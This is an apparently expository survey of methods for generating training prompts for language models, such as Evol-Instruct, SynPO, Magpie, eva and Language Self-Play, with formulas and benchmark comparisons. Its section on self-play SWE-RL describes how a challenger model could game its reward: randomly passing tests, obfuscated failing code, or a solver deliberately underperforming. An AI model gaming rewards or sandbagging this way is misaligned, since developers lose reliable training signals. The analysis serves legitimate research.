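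Repeated rewriting can also make prompts too complex. Five of the six operations add difficulty, so about half of the prompts that change in all four rounds become harder every time. An 11-word question about a career could grow to around 90 words as conditions accumulate. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as rewriters over three rounds and found that overly complex, hard-to-understand prompts lowered the performance of the models trained on them. The smaller rewriter tended to produce the more complex prompts, so a larger rewriter does not necessarily write harder ones.

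### Turning keywords into prompts

A model that is shown whole prompts when writing new ones tends to stay close to them. SynPO, the method in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024), gives the model only three keywords. It first trains the model to write prompts, using 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, a program picks two keywords from it and a third, the noise keyword, from a different prompt. The model learns to produce the original prompt from these three words.

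Suppose the original prompt is "How do I keep tomato plants alive in a heatwave?" and the keywords are "tomato", "heatwave" and "invoice". The correct output doesn't mention invoices, so the model learns to leave out keywords that don't fit. Without a noise keyword like "invoice", it would learn to use every keyword, even when the result is strained.

SynPO takes three keywords from each of many paragraphs in RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. Keywords from the same paragraph are usually related, and different paragraphs cover different subjects. Dong and colleagues prepared a million such lists and generated about 50,000 prompts in each round of training. The policies were supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, and a copy of each wrote its prompts. SynPO therefore doesn't need a very large model to write prompts, but it needs a hundred times as many seeds as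 Self-Instruct used.

In a sample of 1,000, SynPO's prompts were less similar to each other than those from UltraFeedback or Self-Instruct. This is a useful check for repetition, but random sentences would pass it too. The prompts' topics also reflect the web text rather than what people ask chatbots about.

SynPO does little to remove bad prompts directly. It discards keyword lists that contain personal names or very common words such as "the", then filters mainly by comparing answers. Another fine-tuned copy of the model rewrites the policy's answer, and SynPO keeps the prompt only if a scoring model rates the rewritten answer clearly above the starting model's answer. An unclear prompt can pass this test if the two answers are based on different interpretations of it.

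### Planning before writing

CoT-Self-Instruct, which Yu and colleagues developed at Meta, has the model set out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it writes a new prompt. Its seeds are about 4,000 real requests from WildChat that had passed the RIP filter. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model sorts these seeds into eight categories, such as writing and storytelling, technical and programming, or business and marketing.

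The program picks a category and draws two seed prompts from it. The model then lists what the two have in common, plans a similar prompt and writes it. For example, the seeds might ask for a bedtime story about a timid dragon and a short play set in a lighthouse. The model might list fiction, a small cast and a short length as common features, then plan to combine a fearful hero with an isolated setting. The new prompt could be "Write a short radio play about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark". Seeds from different categories, such as storytelling and coding, could lead to unnatural prompts.

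The writer produces 32 candidate prompts from each pair of seeds. A reward model scores several responses to each candidate, and the program keeps the candidate whose lowest-scoring response has the highest reward. With 5,000 pairs, the writer generates 160,000 candidates and the program keeps 5,000. Even with four responses per candidate, the reward model would have to score 640,000 responses.

Because rewards differ between topics, CoT-Self-Instruct compares only candidates from the same pair, whereas RIP applies one cut-off to all prompts. Suppose four story prompts have lowest rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four coding prompts have lowest rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 8. Keeping the best half of all eight would leave only coding prompts, even if the story prompts were good. Keeping the best half within each topic would leave two of each.

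This preserves the mix of topics that the program draws, which may not match what users ask for. If the program draws all eight categories with equal probability, each supplies an eighth of the new prompts, even one that accounts for only 2% of real requests. As with RIP, selecting prompts by their lowest reward also removes clear requests that the model sometimes gets badly wrong.

The new prompts were more complex than the human ones and drew longer answers. Since judges often prefer longer answers, DPO can make the answers even longer. Yu and colleagues countered this by choosing the shorter answer as the preferred one when scores were close.

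### Sampling the user's side of a conversation

Magpie generates prompts without any seed prompts. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. Xu and colleagues give a model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues the text by writing a user's request. Each run gives a different request because the model samples its words at random.

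Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated three million prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated one million. The smaller model wrote its prompts in about an hour and a half on four GPUs, and answering them took another 50 hours. For preference training, the same model writes five answers to each of 100,000 selected prompts, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.

It is not clear why this works so well even when developers train a model to predict only the assistant's answers, not the user's requests. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model still retains some memory of the kinds of prompts in its training data. If so, Magpie recovers something like the unpublished prompt mix that Meta used.

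More than half of the prompts written by the 70-billion-parameter model asked for information. The next most common categories were creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Reasoning tasks were too rare, and models trained on the data did worse on them. Xu and colleagues added 150,000 prompts in mathematics, code and reasoning, which they generated by first telling the model that it was an assistant for a particular subject. Fewer than 1% of the items contained potentially harmful requests or answers, so a policy trained on them gets little practice at refusing. In longer conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role.

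### Who wrote the prompts?

The main experiments vary widely in how well they fit the name "self-generated," which suggests that a model wrote its own training prompts with little human help.

| Method | Writer of the prompts | Model trained on them | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 175 human-written tasks |
| Self-Rewarding | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 2 70B | 3,200 human-written prompts |
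| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 model-written prompts, based on 175 human-written tasks |
| SynPO | Copy of the starting policy, trained to write prompts | Mistral 7B, Llama-3-8B | 18,000 prompts by people and models, and keywords from web text |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | Not named | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 4,000 real user requests |
| Magpie | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B without chat training | None |

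Only GPT-3 and the SynPO models clearly wrote their own prompts, and SynPO's prompt writer stays the same while the policy improves. SynPO also relied on GPT-4 Turbo to answer its seed prompts, and the prompt writer learned to produce these answers along with the prompts. For CoT-Self-Instruct, Yu and colleagues name the prompt writer only in their mathematics experiments, where Qwen3-4B wrote the prompts and Qwen3-4B-Base, the version without chat training, learned from them.

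When the model that writes the prompts is stronger than the policy or has had more training, some of the policy's improvement may come from that model's abilities. A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available may not get the same benefit.

The number of seeds can also understate how much human work went into a method. Magpie has none, but the model that writes its prompts was trained on more than ten million examples of answers and preferences. Some of SynPO's seeds come from Evol-Instruct, where ChatGPT rewrote prompts that text-davinci-003 had written in imitation of 175 human ones. CoT-Self-Instruct needs a log of real requests, which a developer without many users lacks.

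### Human and synthetic prompts in recent models

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the prompt sources for its open Olmo models. The table shows some of the sources listed in *Olmo 3* (2025), though closed models may use very different mixes. The WildChat figures appear in a copy of the list in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models that learn from it.

| Source of prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
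|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 302,406 | 30,248 |
| Precise instruction following | 136,833 | 35,057 |
| Python algorithms | 186,345 | 24,096 |
| Science | 99,268 | 26,134 |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 0 |
| Two sets of multi-turn conversations | 0 | 10,000 |

Both stages use real user requests from WildChat, but in different proportions. Supervised fine-tuning used more than twice as many WildChat prompts as prompts for precise instruction following, while preference training used slightly fewer WildChat prompts than instruction-following ones. The developers added synthetic multi-turn conversations because users often talk to a model over several turns. *Alignment Pretraining* later used the same recipe for both stages, so one developer's choice of prompts can spread to other research.

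*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, reprints part of the list for the earlier OLMo 2 models, which have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Preference training used about 367,000 to 378,000 prompts, depending on the model, and at least 17,703 came from WildChat. Other groups contained prompts with added conditions that a program can check, much like the constraints in Evol-Instruct. If a user wrote the original request and a developer's program added the condition, the prompt is partly human and partly synthetic, so it doesn't fit into a simple count of each kind.

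## How can new prompts be fitted to what the model finds hard?

Evol-Instruct applies the same six operations to every prompt, whether the policy already answers it well or always fails. To target a policy's weaknesses with new prompts, a developer needs a rule that turns the policy's results into new tasks. Researchers who train agents in mazes and robot simulators worked on such rules before anyone tried them on language models, and eva takes its central idea from their work.

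### Three rules for setting tasks

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the problem unsupervised environment design. A developer describes a family of tasks but leaves some details open, such as where the walls of a maze go. A procedure fills in those details to suit the agent's current abilities, the agent trains on the resulting tasks, and the cycle repeats. For a language model, the procedure fills in the whole text of the prompt.

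The simplest procedure, domain randomization, fills in the details at random. Randomly placed blocks seldom form corridors, so the agent gets little practice with anything like a real maze. Another option is to look for tasks on which the agent earns the lowest reward. This adapts to the agent, but the lowest reward of all comes from a maze whose goal is walled in, and no agent can learn anything from that. Dennis and colleagues maximise regret instead. In the notation for prompts and responses, it is

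$$\text{regret}(\pi,x)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Three invented mazes show the difference:

| Maze | Agent's average reward | Best achievable reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Winding corridor | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Walled-in goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A procedure that minimises reward picks the maze with the walled-in goal. Even a perfect agent would earn nothing there, so regret is zero, and a procedure that maximises regret picks the maze with the winding corridor instead.

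The same rules are much older than machine learning, and decision theorists use them when the probabilities are unknown. They credit the random rule to Laplace, the worst-case rule to Wald and the regret rule to Savage. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two environments. One policy earns 0 in both, and the other earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Wald's rule picks the first policy, giving up a possible 100 points to avoid losing 1. Savage's rule picks the second, because its regret is never more than 1.

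Regret also comes with a guarantee. If the task-setter and the agent reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour, no other policy would give the agent a smaller maximum regret across tasks. Real training may never reach such an equilibrium.

The best achievable reward is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent to estimate it. PAIRED estimates regret as the second agent's best reward in a maze minus the first agent's average. A third network designs the mazes and gets more reward when this difference is larger, so it gets none if both agents fail. If the agents' reward includes a bonus for speed, the difference is largest in the easiest maze that the first agent can't yet solve, so difficulty should rise in small steps.

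The researchers then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's agents solved one difficult maze in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Agents trained against a reward-minimising designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but PAIRED was also the only method whose training mazes grew more complex.

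### How good are the estimates?

PAIRED needs two extra networks, and the one that designs mazes is hard to train. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, a method that needs neither. ACCEL keeps a store of mazes with high estimated regret and makes small random edits to them, such as adding or removing a block. It tests the agent on each edited maze and stores the maze only if its estimated regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL soon produced mazes with more blocks and longer routes than the other methods. It relies on the assumption that a small edit changes regret only slightly.

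ACCEL estimates regret by comparing the reward the agent obtains with the reward it predicted, counting only cases where the actual reward was higher. A related estimate subtracts the predicted reward from the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in that maze. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked both estimates on 2,500 mazes for a simulated robot, whose success rates ranged evenly from 0 to 100% across the mazes.

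Neither estimate reliably identified the mazes that the robot solved only some of the time. The one based on the highest reward was uncorrelated with this property and rose slightly with the success rate, so it favoured mazes that the robot had already mastered. The other was weakly correlated but so noisy that it ranked many mastered mazes alongside the useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause was poor predictions by the robot, which senses only part of its surroundings.

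Regret itself worked well when they could calculate it. When they used only mazes known to be solvable, ranking them by how often the robot failed did as well as their best method, but the same ranking did badly once the pool included unsolvable mazes. The failure rate was therefore useful only with a separate check that the task was possible.

Their own method doesn't need this check because it ranks mazes by $p(1-p)$, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$, which is zero for unsolvable mazes. For tasks with a continuous reward, they suggest using the variance of the rewards from repeated attempts. But in eva's comparison of signals for choosing prompts, variance did worse than random choice.

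### How eva estimates regret

Ye and colleagues replace the best achievable reward with the best reward among the policy's own responses. When training offline, they subtract the lowest reward:

$$\widehat{\text{regret}}(x)=\max_i r(x,y_i)-\min_i r(x,y_i).$$

This is the reward gap. The online version subtracts the average reward instead. Neither version requires the policy to predict its own reward, which was the suspected weakness in the robot experiments.

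But the best of six responses may be far from the best possible one. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of six responses averages about 2.5 standard deviations, whatever the mean reward. The gap therefore measures how inconsistent the policy is, which is a good guide to regret only when the best answer the policy sometimes gives is close to the best possible. Ye and colleagues expect the estimate to become more accurate as the policy improves. They also see an advantage in giving a low score to prompts on which the policy always fails. This filters out impossible prompts, but also hard ones that have a good answer.

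A learned reward also weakens the protection against impossible tasks. In a maze with a walled-in goal, every route earns zero, so there is no gap between the rewards. But if a prompt asks for next week's lottery numbers, a reward model might give 7 to an answer explaining why nobody can know them and 1 to an answer that makes some up. The gap is 6, so eva would rate the prompt highly. The policy can learn something from this prompt, but it would learn little more from a rewritten version that asks for ten weeks of numbers.

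### From reward gaps to new prompts

Eva's standard offline settings start from a policy that has already had a round of DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The next round has five steps:

1. The policy writes six responses to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scores all 60,000. The gap between the highest and lowest score becomes the prompt's weight.
2. A program draws 2,500 of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
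3. A language model rewrites each of these four times using Evol-Instruct, each version building on the last. This gives up to 10,000 new prompts.
4. The program mixes 8,000 new prompts with 2,000 of the originals, choosing both at random.
5. The policy writes six responses to each prompt in the mix, ArmoRM scores them, and DPO trains on the best and worst.

The next round starts again from the new mix, so it can rewrite prompts that are already rewrites.

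Ye and colleagues describe this as a game between a creator, which writes prompts, and a solver, which answers them, but the creator isn't trained. Its instructions stay the same, and its input doesn't include the policy's responses or their scores. The policy's results affect only which prompts are rewritten. The paper lists two default models for rewriting, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompts are not self-generated.

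Offline eva also skips ACCEL's step of testing an edited maze before training on it. It picks rewritten prompts at random, on the assumption that variations on a large-gap prompt will also have large gaps. This assumption is riskier for text than for mazes. Adding "in one sentence" to a request for a proof can turn a task the policy sometimes manages into one it never does, and one of Evol-Instruct's operations replaces the prompt with a new one on a related subject.

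A developer could check the assumption with almost no extra computation. Step 5 already produces six scores for every rewritten prompt, so a program could drop prompts with small gaps between scores before training. The standard DPO loss does not depend on how far apart the two scores in a pair were. It therefore treats a pair scored 5.1 and 5.0 the same as a pair scored 9 and 3, even if the small difference is noise.

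### What does rewriting add?

Ye and colleagues ran the second round with and without rewriting to separate its effect from that of selection. They also compared drawing prompts in proportion to the gap with taking those with the largest gaps.

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 |
| Drawn by gap, not rewritten | 55.3 |
| Largest gaps, not rewritten | 56.1 |
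| Drawn at random, rewritten | 57.5 |
| Largest gaps, rewritten | 59.5 |
| Drawn by gap, rewritten (standard eva) | 60.1 |

Rewriting added 4.8 points when the program sampled prompts according to their gaps and 3.4 when it took those with the largest gaps. Even randomly chosen prompts did better after rewriting than selected ones without it, so rewriting appears to matter more than selection.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the runs without rewriting trained only on the selected subset (2,500 prompts under the standard settings), while the runs with rewriting had 10,000. The policy had also already trained on those 2,500 prompts in the first round. Some of the 4.8 points may therefore come from having more prompts, or new ones, rather than prompts better suited to the policy. A run on 10,000 rewrites that were no harder than the originals would help separate these explanations.

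A test of other rewriting methods comes close to this. Single-step variations in the style of Self-Instruct, told to keep prompts about the same length, gave 57.2%. Rewriting for quality gave 58.7%, and for complexity 60.6%. Harder prompts seem to help, but even the Self-Instruct-style variations, which weren't designed to be harder, gained 5.6 points over having no second round. Each result comes from a single run on the same 9-billion-parameter model, so differences of a point or two mean little.

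Some direct evidence also suggests that the prompts became harder. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated their complexity from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.90 for the original prompts to 3.84 after one round of eva, then to 3.92 and 3.98 in the next two rounds. But the rewriting instructions call for more complex prompts, so the average would probably rise even if prompts were selected at random. The ratings therefore can't show that eva adjusted the difficulty to the policy.

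### Rewriting prompts during training

In offline eva, the gaps can become out of date. The policy may learn to answer a prompt consistently early in a round, while the procedure goes on treating it as a weak point until the next scoring. The online version measures and rewrites prompts throughout training and keeps the new ones in a buffer. Each training step uses eight prompts, and there are three phases:

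- **Warm-up:** All eight prompts come from the original set. Eva takes the four whose best response most exceeds the average and writes four new versions of each, which adds 16 prompts to the buffer. This continues until the buffer holds 3,200.
- **Mix-up:** Four prompts come from the original set and four from the buffer, with higher-scoring prompts more likely to be drawn. Eva again adds 16 new versions. To keep the buffer at the same size, it removes the four prompts it has just used and the oldest of the rest.
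- **Bootstrap:** Once the original prompts run out, all eight come from the buffer. Eva writes two new versions of each of the best four, so eight prompts enter the buffer and eight leave.

At 16 prompts per step, the warm-up should take 200 steps, although Ye and colleagues report 400. In the mix-up phase, 16 prompts enter the buffer at each step and the policy trains on four, so about three quarters of the new prompts leave it unused. This surplus is wasteful, but it lets the sampling favour prompts with high scores.

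With 10,000 original prompts, the third phase begins after the policy has trained on roughly 17,000 to 18,000 prompts, depending on the length of the warm-up. Every training prompt in this phase is a rewrite, and many are rewrites of rewrites. Only the longer runs, of 20,000 and 30,000 prompts, reached it. The balance between old and new prompts in the second phase made little difference. Drawing a quarter or three quarters of each batch from the buffer, instead of half, changed the Arena-Hard win rate by at most 1.3 points.

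### One model as Challenger and Solver

Eva's prompt writer follows fixed instructions, whereas *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains the prompt writer as well. A single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both writes the prompts and answers them. As the Challenger, it is told to write a task that will stress-test another language model. As the Solver, it receives only the task and answers it. The method needs no seed prompts, though the instructions have slots where a developer can name a type of task and supply a template.

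In each round, the Challenger writes $N$ prompts $q_1,\dots,q_N$, and the Solver writes $G$ answers to each. The value of a prompt is the average reward of its answers:

$$V(q_i)=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R(q_i,a_i^j).$$

The Solver's advantage for an answer is its reward minus the prompt's value. The Challenger's advantage for a prompt is the average value of all the prompts minus the value of that one:

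$$A_{\text{Sol}}(q_i,a_i^j)=R(q_i,a_i^j)-V(q_i),\qquad A_{\text{Ch}}(q_i)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}V(q_k)-V(q_i).$$

Training therefore makes the Solver more likely to write answers that beat its average, and the Challenger more likely to write prompts that the Solver answers badly. This is a zero-sum game, and the Challenger follows the same reward-minimising rule that produced walled-in goals in the maze experiments.

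The three invented prompts used earlier to compare selection signals show how this differs from a regret-based rule. The last column gives the advantage the Challenger would get if its reward were the gap.

| Prompt | Answers' rewards | Value | Challenger's advantage | Advantage based on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.0, 8.2, 7.9, 8.1 | 8.05 | −3.02 | −1.9 |
| Mixed | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | −0.97 | 3.8 |
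| Hard | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.05 | 3.98 | −1.9 |

Under the zero-sum rule, the Challenger learns to write more prompts like the hard one. The Solver's advantages on that prompt are all between −0.15 and 0.15, so the Solver can learn almost nothing from it. On the mixed prompt, its advantages range from −3 to 3, yet training makes the Challenger slightly less likely to write prompts like that one.

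The Challenger's advantage also depends on average rewards, which can differ between topics for reasons unrelated to answer quality. If the reward model scores every answer about tax law two points lower than equally good answers about cooking, the Challenger will gain by asking about tax law.

### What keeps the Challenger's prompts sensible?

If the Challenger were trained only to minimise the reward, it could produce strings of characters that no one can answer. To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues add a second KL penalty to the one that ordinary preference training applies only to responses. The second penalty applies to the prompts, and penalises the Challenger for moving away from those that the original model would write from the same instructions.

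If the Solver stayed fixed, the best Challenger would follow the same kind of formula as the best policy in ordinary preference training:

$$\pi^*_{\text{Ch}}(q)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(q)\,e^{-V(q)/\beta}.$$

A meaningless string has such a low probability under the reference model that low-scoring answers can't easily make up for it, but they can for a fluent, impossible request. Suppose answers to the impossible request score two points lower than answers to an ordinary one. With $\beta=0.5$, this multiplies the impossible request's probability relative to the ordinary one's by $e^4$, or about 55. If the reference model would write the impossible request one time in a thousand and the ordinary one five times in a thousand, the best Challenger would write the impossible one about eleven times as often as the ordinary one.

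The sample prompts in Kuba and colleagues' paper follow this pattern. After 500 rounds of training, the Challenger generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air from one scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The Solver's output described the last two as extremely or highly challenging, "if not impossible". The three examples are hand-picked and don't show how common such requests were, but a reward-minimising rule would be expected to produce them.

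Some runs eventually degenerated into nonsense despite the penalty, so Kuba and colleagues added a quality score, $R_Q$. The original model rates each prompt and answer together from 0 to 7, with up to two points for whether the prompt contains an identifiable task and is clear and specific, and up to five for the answer. The Solver's reward becomes $R+R_Q$, and the Challenger's becomes $V_Q-V$, where $V_Q$ is the average quality score for the prompt. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players gain from higher quality.

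The new reward discourages impossible requests, since poor answers to them lose most of the five points. It somewhat resembles regret because it subtracts the Solver's reward from a measure of success, but regret compares two policies using one grader, while $V_Q-V$ compares two graders on the same answers. The Challenger earns most when the original model scores the answers high and the reward model scores them low. That may happen because the prompt is clear and demanding and the reward model has the stricter standard, or because one of the graders is wrong.

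### Can a Challenger win without teaching anything?

A better reward for the Challenger may not be enough. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that a sufficiently intelligent challenger can earn the highest reward available while the solver learns nothing useful. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to insert bugs into real software and then to repair them, with automated tests as the grader. If a fraction $s$ of eight repair attempts succeeds, the reward for inserting a valid bug is

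$$r(s)=\begin{cases}1-1.8\,s & \text{if } 0<s<1,\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1.\end{cases}$$

Unlike the zero-sum reward in Language Self-Play, this one penalises tasks that the solver never completes. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds only rarely, but a bug that it rarely fixes may well survive all eight attempts and be penalised as if it were impossible. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is $1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8$, which peaks at a success rate of about 26%, close to the "around 0.2" that Wei and colleagues give.

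They describe two ways for a challenger to hold the success rate there permanently. The first is a dominant strategy, meaning one that works whatever the solver does. A challenger that writes its own tests could include one that passes at random a quarter of the time. Banning randomness wouldn't help, because the test could calculate a number from the text of the solver's code and pass or fail on that basis. If the challenger can't change the tests, it could insert a function that fails at random and then scramble the program so thoroughly that the solver can't find it. (The solver could still do worse on purpose, so Wei and colleagues concede that this last version isn't strictly dominant.)

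The second way needs much less freedom. A "tunnel-vision" challenger sets only one kind of task, whose difficulty it can adjust. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the challenger can keep adding digits as the solver improves. It can also chain several moderately difficult tasks and require the solver to get all of them right. The success rate stays at the ideal level, but the solver gets no practice at anything else.

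Neither failure stopped the model from improving in the actual experiment, where its score on a benchmark of real software problems rose by 10.4 points over 150 training steps. But the challenger's reward for difficulty contributed very little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally, regardless of how often the solver fixed it, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the challenger too little information to learn what makes a bug suitably hard. A challenger that learns so little from its reward is also unlikely to learn to exploit it.

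Other choices mattered more. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than generating new ones as the model improved. When simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, and it did better when instructed to remove large pieces of code.

### Do these failures carry over to learned rewards?

The argument for a dominant strategy assumes that the challenger can interfere with the grading. In eva and Language Self-Play, the prompt writer can't change the reward model, but the prompt is part of the reward model's input. On an unfamiliar prompt, the scores may depend on details of the response that are unrelated to quality. Much like the test that calculates a number from the solver's code, such scores would be the same every time for the same text, but the policy couldn't predict them. Even if the policy learned which answer scores best on one such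 prompt, this would not help with the next. A challenger rewarded for large gaps could therefore keep earning reward from the reward model's errors.

In the zero-sum version of Language Self-Play, the Challenger, which writes the prompts, can earn reward with a prompt to which every possible answer scores badly, even if the scores aren't erratic. The Solver has no way to score well on such a prompt.

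The argument also assumes a challenger that learns to exploit its reward, but eva's prompt writer doesn't learn. Selection could still have a similar effect over many rounds. If the reward model's errors create large gaps on certain prompts, eva will rewrite those prompts more often, and some of the new versions will trigger the same errors. Ye and colleagues ran at most three rounds of offline eva, which gave this effect little time to build up.

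Tunnel vision carries over to preference training most easily, because it requires only a kind of prompt with adjustable difficulty, and preference training has many. For example, a story without the letter "e" gets harder to write as the requested length increases, and a list of formatting rules gets harder to follow as it grows. Eva limits the risk by rewriting prompts in several ways and keeping some of the original prompts, though these eventually run out in the online version.

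In Language Self-Play, the KL penalty discourages this kind of narrowing. Suppose 1% of the original model's prompts are of one kind, and the Challenger comes to write only that kind. The penalty is then at least $\beta\ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, that minimum is less than half a point of reward, so under the zero-sum rule the Challenger would gain overall if the Solver's answers to those prompts scored half a point below its average.

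## Do self-generated prompts raise win rates on held-out benchmarks?

Developers who train a model on generated prompts usually report a rise in its win rate on a public benchmark. The rise may only mean that the model gained from further training after its original prompts ran out, which is still useful. A stronger result would be a larger gain than the same number of human-written prompts would produce. Nearly every experiment finds a gain from further training, but few include an equal number of human-written prompts for comparison. In those that do, generated prompts usually lead by zero to seven points.

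### Three benchmarks with a model as judge

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca. For each one, a judge, which is a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the reference model compared with itself scores 50%.

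Long answers have an advantage here. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and it won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they told it to be concise, it won 22.9%. Their correction starts by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

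$\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the overall quality of the tested model and the reference model, and $\Delta$ is how much longer the tested model's answer is. Dividing $\Delta$ by its standard deviation $s$ puts length differences on a common scale, and $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate. If two models are equally good, $\phi$ is 0.6 and one model's answers are longer by $s$, that model's predicted win rate is 61% before the correction and 50% after it.

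Correcting for length doesn't remove its whole effect on win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate was 41.9% with the concise instruction and 51.6% with the detailed one, although the concise answers may have left out something useful.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts chosen from 200,000 that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. Li and colleagues kept prompts with at least six and drew two from each of 250 topics. For each prompt, a judge model writes its own answer, then rates the tested model's answer against one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on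 a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so each tested model receives 1,000 judgments.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10 without comparing it with another model's. The benchmark is poor at distinguishing models of similar quality. Li and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for 20 leading models and found that only 22.6% of pairs had non-overlapping intervals on MT-Bench, compared with 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard.

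### Rewritten prompts against new ones

Eva raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's Arena-Hard win rate from 51.6% to 60.1% in a second round of DPO. Ye and colleagues also ran the second round on 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts without rewriting them, and reached 59.8%. A developer with more prompts like these could therefore have achieved nearly the same gain without eva.

The comparison looks better for eva with three relatives of DPO that use other loss functions. All figures are Arena-Hard win rates in percent.

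| Training method | After one round | Second round, eva | Second round, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |

Ye and colleagues used one random seed and give no confidence intervals for these results. If the intervals are about two points either side, as in the RIP experiments, two scores must differ by nearly three points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Eva's lead is well above that with SimPO, just above it with ORPO and below it with SPPO and DPO. Such intervals cover only the variation in judging a finished model. Retraining the model with another seed could also change its score, and nobody has measured by how much.

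The differences are much smaller on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The DPO model's win rate rose from 55.01% to 55.35% with eva and to 55.74% with new prompts. Eva's largest lead over new prompts on this benchmark was 1.45 points, again with SimPO.

Eva led on MT-Bench with all four methods, by 0.14 to 0.26 points. Ye and colleagues highlight the follow-up questions, where eva raised the DPO model's average grade from 8.32 to 8.75. Across 80 questions, that is a net gain of about 34 points. Three of the follow-ups they print as examples rose from 2 to 10, 3 to 10 and 8 to 9, which accounts for 16 of those points.

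Ye and colleagues call the additional UltraFeedback prompts "new human prompts", since most of the collection comes from people. But Dong and colleagues list Evol-Instruct, the method eva uses to rewrite prompts, among UltraFeedback's sources. The experiment therefore compares rewritten prompts with a mixture of human and rewritten ones, and a control with only human prompts might score higher or lower.

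### What happens over more rounds?

After its last round, eva's Arena-Hard win rate was 62.2%, compared with 61.2% for training on new prompts. This comparison overstates the difference because eva had one more round of training. The table aligns the runs by total DPO rounds, including the first, which both approaches share.

| Rounds in total | New prompts, 10,000 a round | Eva, 10,000 a round | New prompts, 20,000 a round | Eva, 20,000 a round |
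|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 47.0 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| 4 | – | 62.2 | – | 61.4 |

With 10,000 prompts a round, eva leads by 0.8 points after three rounds. With 20,000, it leads by more than 13 points, because training on new prompts made the comparison model worse.

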